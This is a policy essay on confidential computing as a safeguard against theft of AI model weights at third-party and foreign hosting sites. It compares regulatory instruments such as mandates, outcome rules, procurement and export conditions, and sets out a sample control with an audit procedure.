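Gekker and colleagues warn that security audits in general can lead companies to improve their scores rather than their defences. They suggest that governments run simulated attacks on AI developers, using what intelligence agencies know about real attackers. This would be a better test than certification, though few governments have enough specialists to do it often. Auditors can also report which attacks they did not test, so that customers do not assume a system protected from administrators is also protected from someone who can physically probe the hardware.

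### Deployment in riskier places

Elsie Jang, a policy researcher at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argues that confidential computing could make some foreign hosting safe enough to allow. In *American AI Exports Program Comments* (2025), a submission to the US Commerce Department, she recommends that officials consider whether the accelerators in an export package support confidential computing. Nvidia makes a similar case for running proprietary models on customers' machines. Unlike Jang, Nvidia sells the technology, and it would sell more chips if model owners agreed.

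Jang claims that confidential computing can protect weights even when local operators or state actors have physical access. This claim is too strong for current hardware, since researchers had published attacks on the memory bus two months earlier. She makes a sounder point in advising officials to ask how thoroughly a chip maker has tested its protections, including through outside audits and rewards for reporting flaws.

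Confidential computing can also increase the total risk of theft if owners respond by using more sites. Suppose it cuts the annual chance of theft at each site from 1% to 0.5%, and the owner then expands from 10 sites to 30. The expected number of thefts rises from 0.10 to 0.15 a year. A regulator should therefore consider an owner's total exposure as well as the protection at each new site.

Hosting a powerful model abroad lets more people use it, even if no one steals the weights. A government might use a locally hosted model for surveillance or hacking while the weights remain secret. Confidential computing does little to prevent this, apart from letting the owner enforce query caps and refuse to renew keys. The owner can argue for hosting abroad anyway because foreign customers may otherwise choose an open model with no such limits, but that argument is persuasive only if the open model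 is nearly as capable.

Deploying model weights at many sites would also complicate any future treaty on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that inspectors would have to monitor every copy of a model, and that keeping the weights in a few very secure places may be the only way to make this possible. Confidential computing could help prove to other parties that weights have not left those places, but if owners also use it to justify hundreds of new sites, inspectors will have far more places to monitor.

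### Hardware lead times and market concentration

At an industry workshop, elsiejang1 learned that Nvidia began researching confidential computing for GPUs in about 2019 because one customer asked for it. Early access to the feature began in July 2023. If another chip maker also needs four years, a rule announced in 2027 will not produce new protected chips until 2031. This is a good reason to announce requirements early, even if they take effect late. A Google representative at the same workshop said that more demand might get the feature added to the roadmap for Google's TPUs. A rule with a firm date would create that demand.

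A mandate that took effect immediately would mostly benefit Nvidia, which appears to be the only company offering confidential computing on the accelerator itself. Anthropic, which also uses Google's and Amazon's chips, would have to move covered models off them and would lose bargaining power with Nvidia. If a developer with a $20 million hosting bill then had to pay 10% more, it would spend an extra $2 million, which is more than the $600,000 cost of a 3% performance loss. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) already describes the market as heavily concentrated in a few large companies.

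Regulators can avoid much of this by requiring a testable property, as Thiergart and colleagues do, rather than a particular technology. They would still need to agree on how to test it. According to Gekker and colleagues, no common standard exists for checking attestation across different makers' hardware. Jang adds that NIST last updated its main guidance on confidential computing in February 2023, five months before the first confidential GPUs shipped, and that China's 2025 national standard does not cover accelerators either. Without a shared test, a regulator would have to rely on each chip maker's own definition of what counts as passing.

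### Monitoring for misuse

A cloud company that cannot read a customer's memory cannot tell whether the customer is running a legitimate service or planning a cyberattack. In *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, Nvidia acknowledges that providers cannot assume a customer's workload is harmless. A thief could even run stolen weights on a rented confidential virtual machine, which would hide them from the provider.

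How much oversight disappears depends on what the TEE hides and from whom. If it protects only the weights, the model owner can still read prompts and look for misuse. Cohere's encrypted service also hides prompts from the model owner, who then cannot check them for misuse. A law meant to stop weight theft does not need to require that prompts be hidden from the owner.

Without reading the memory, the provider can still see who pays, how many chips they use and for how long. A US export rule that took effect in November 2026 depends on this sort of information. It restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres that give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than the computing power of roughly 760 H100s. Exporters must keep records of how these data centres check their customers' ownership (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*,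 2026). But the provider cannot tell from this information whether a small customer is designing a weapon.

Attested monitoring is a partial answer. Anthropic has suggested that its loader could run the model only on prompts signed by a safety classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. The classifier would examine each prompt inside a TEE and sign it if it found nothing dangerous. An auditor could confirm from the loader's measurement that this rule was in force, and nobody outside the TEE would need to read the prompt.

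A classifier that screens prompts makes mistakes, and in a fully private system no human can review them without the user's consent. If a service handles 10 million prompts a day and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, it turns away 10,000 legitimate requests daily. Staff cannot tell these from real attacks unless the users reveal what they wrote. Investigators also lose the old conversations that might show how an attacker prepared. A service could let users appeal by disclosing a blocked prompt, which would help honest users, but investigators would learn little about users who did not appeal.

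Auditors can at least check what the monitoring software does. Cohere plans to publish the code that runs its encrypted service so independent auditors can confirm it does not log or leak data, as Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*. Auditors could check a safety classifier in the same way, though a developer may prefer to show them its detection rules privately, because publishing the rules would help attackers avoid detection.

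### Five instruments compared

| Instrument | Who bears the cost | Enforcement | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate to use confidential computing | Developers, through slower machines, extra staff and higher chip prices | Fines if attestation records are missing | Developers meet the rule with vulnerable hardware |
| Outcome rule that accepts confidential computing | Developers, who can choose the cheapest adequate method, and a regulator that needs experts | Audits and attack tests, with fines for failure | Vague wording lets weak protection pass |
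| Procurement condition | Taxpayers, through higher bids | Rejecting bids or ending contracts | Only the government's copies get protection |
| Export-licence condition | Chip sellers and foreign operators, through delays and inspections | Refusing or withdrawing licences | A new administration drops it, or nobody checks after delivery |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | Payment for published tests and working hardware | Companies do not adopt the results |

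Of these options, a mandate is the easiest to check, but probably also the easiest to comply with without protecting the weights well. It would also give chip makers a captive market. Nvidia already tells customers in healthcare and finance that regulation requires confidential computing "in many cases", although none of the main AI laws in the EU or the United States requires it. The largest companies may not need a mandate. According to Gekker and colleagues, Microsoft and OpenAI are working to bring confidential computing to production on Azure, as are Amazon and Anthropic on AWS. But companies can stop voluntary projects when budgets tighten, and these projects do not cover a developer that sends its weights to a cheaper host.

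A rule that sets a security outcome can treat a guarded building owned by the developer differently from a customer's server room. Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, describes Illinois's new law as requiring safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. Unless a rule worded this way also specifies which attackers the safeguards must stop and how they will be tested, enforcement will turn into a legal dispute over what the wording requires.

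Procurement rules could take effect sooner than general regulation because a government can set terms for its own purchases. Gekker and colleagues point to Section 1627 of the US defence authorisation bill for 2026, which would set physical and cybersecurity requirements for companies that supply AI to the Department of Defense. The British government plans to spend £400 million on specialised AI chips for a public supercomputer, and a buyer of that size could ask for memory isolation and independent testing. A developer might still protect only the government's copy of the model and keep the same weights on ordinary servers for everyone else. The contract should therefore cover every copy, though the supplier may then raise its price or decline to bid.

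The rescinded US framework on AI exports shows how an export condition might work. In certain countries, approved operators hosting controlled models would have had to ensure that weights were accessible only through a "narrow, well-defined API", according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). This condition was stricter than the framework's general cloud-security standard because it was meant to stop even a rogue employee with physical access. Operators could choose which technology to use to meet it.

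The Commerce Department withdrew the unenforced framework in November 2026, 22 months after issuing it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Chip makers cannot plan designs around rules that change this often. Sellers also have reason to oppose such rules. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* quotes an Nvidia vice-president who said the framework "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security".

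The new rule on remote computing may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes the department's earlier advice that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. A security condition in a chip licence is probably safer legally, because the chip itself is an export. Officials could require operators to supply attestation records and treat a refusal as a warning sign, as the new rule does when a data centre will not explain its customer checks.

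Public funding avoids most legal disputes and can start before suitable hardware exists. In January 2026 Britain announced a joint research programme by its technology ministry, its AI Security Institute and its National Cyber Security Centre. In *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), the government asks companies which protections they can add to existing machines, which they must build in from the start, and what testing would make the results credible. Britain's £1.1 billion hardware plan also includes £18 million for hardware security research, less than 2% of the total. The £18 million could pay for many independent attacks on existing chips, but probably not for developing a leading accelerator.

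An outcome rule limited to dangerous models on other companies' machines seems to be the best main policy, because it makes the model's owner responsible without prescribing a particular technology. Governments should fund testing first, since a regulator cannot enforce such a rule without credible tests. Procurement can create early demand, while export conditions are useful mainly where no domestic regulator has authority.

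### A sample control

The control below is the author's illustration. It could form part of an outcome rule, with confidential computing as one accepted way to comply.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Up to five of the infrastructure provider's administrators, technicians or managers, working together with full control of the host's software and $10,000 of equipment |
| Covered weights | Unpublished weights on third-party machines, including compressed copies and adapters, if training used more than 10²⁵ operations or the regulator has designated the model as dangerous |
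| Key holder | The model owner, or an independent company it appoints, controls the wrapping key and release policy. Two people must approve any change. The provider never holds the key |
| Accepted evidence | For every key release, a fresh signed report covers the processor and all accelerators. It shows approved software and firmware, protected connections, debugging turned off and processor identifiers on the owner's list. Another design may supply different evidence if it passes the same attack tests |
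| Patch deadline | Within 14 days of a critical fix, or 72 hours if attackers are using the flaw, the owner blocks old versions and every machine restarts on the new one or erases the weights |
| Physical safeguards | An independent inspector lists and seals each server. Electronic seals alert the owner, who blocks the server until someone has inspected it. An inspector attends all repairs |
| Exceptions | The regulator may allow up to 72 hours of emergency operation at an existing site, but no exception permits the provider to hold the key |

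The sample's scope borrows from the rescinded export framework, which also excluded published weights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). The sample sets a lower threshold than the framework did and lets the regulator add models, because a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token could fall below either threshold.

The rule on keys resembles Nvidia's division of responsibilities for customer sites, in which a separate authority decides whether to release keys. Nvidia says the supplier of confidential-computing software should not hold production keys unless it is explicitly running a trusted key-release service. It also says the customer that supplies the data should not receive the keys or readable weights.

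The control does not cover a government that seizes the building. An owner that fears this needs a stricter rule or a different site.

### How an auditor would check it

Suppose the owner runs the 1-terabyte model on 1,000 rented servers, each of which loads the weights 12 times a year.

1. The auditor compares the owner's register of copies with storage and billing records. An unlisted copy that the provider could decrypt is a failure.
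2. A program checks all 12,000 expected key releases against their attestation reports and the list of approved chips. If the KMS log contains 12,003 releases, the owner must explain the other three.
3. The auditor loads dummy weights containing a known pattern onto a test server, then takes full control of the host and searches for the pattern in its memory, crash files and network traffic. Finding it is a failure.
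4. The auditor requests a key with debugging turned on, with outdated firmware, with one unprotected GPU, from an unlisted processor and with an old report. The KMS must refuse all five requests. It must also reject a policy change that only one administrator has approved.
5. The auditor compares the release date of each critical fix with the date when the KMS blocked the old version and the last affected machine restarted. A machine still running the old version on day 15 is a failure.
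6. At the data centre, the auditor opens a test server without warning to see whether the seal sends an alert and the owner blocks the machine. The auditor then inspects 60 servers chosen at random.

If someone has tampered with 5% of the 1,000 servers, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one tampered server. If someone has tampered with only one server, the chance is 6%. The auditor therefore also needs the seal records for all the servers and video of any unexplained gap.

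Forged reports are harder to find because, if an attacker has stolen an approved chip's signing key, the resulting key release looks ordinary in the KMS log. The auditor can check each release against the owner's record of servers that started and began answering customers. A release with no matching server suggests that someone else received the decryption key, and the owner should treat every copy of the weights encrypted with it as exposed.
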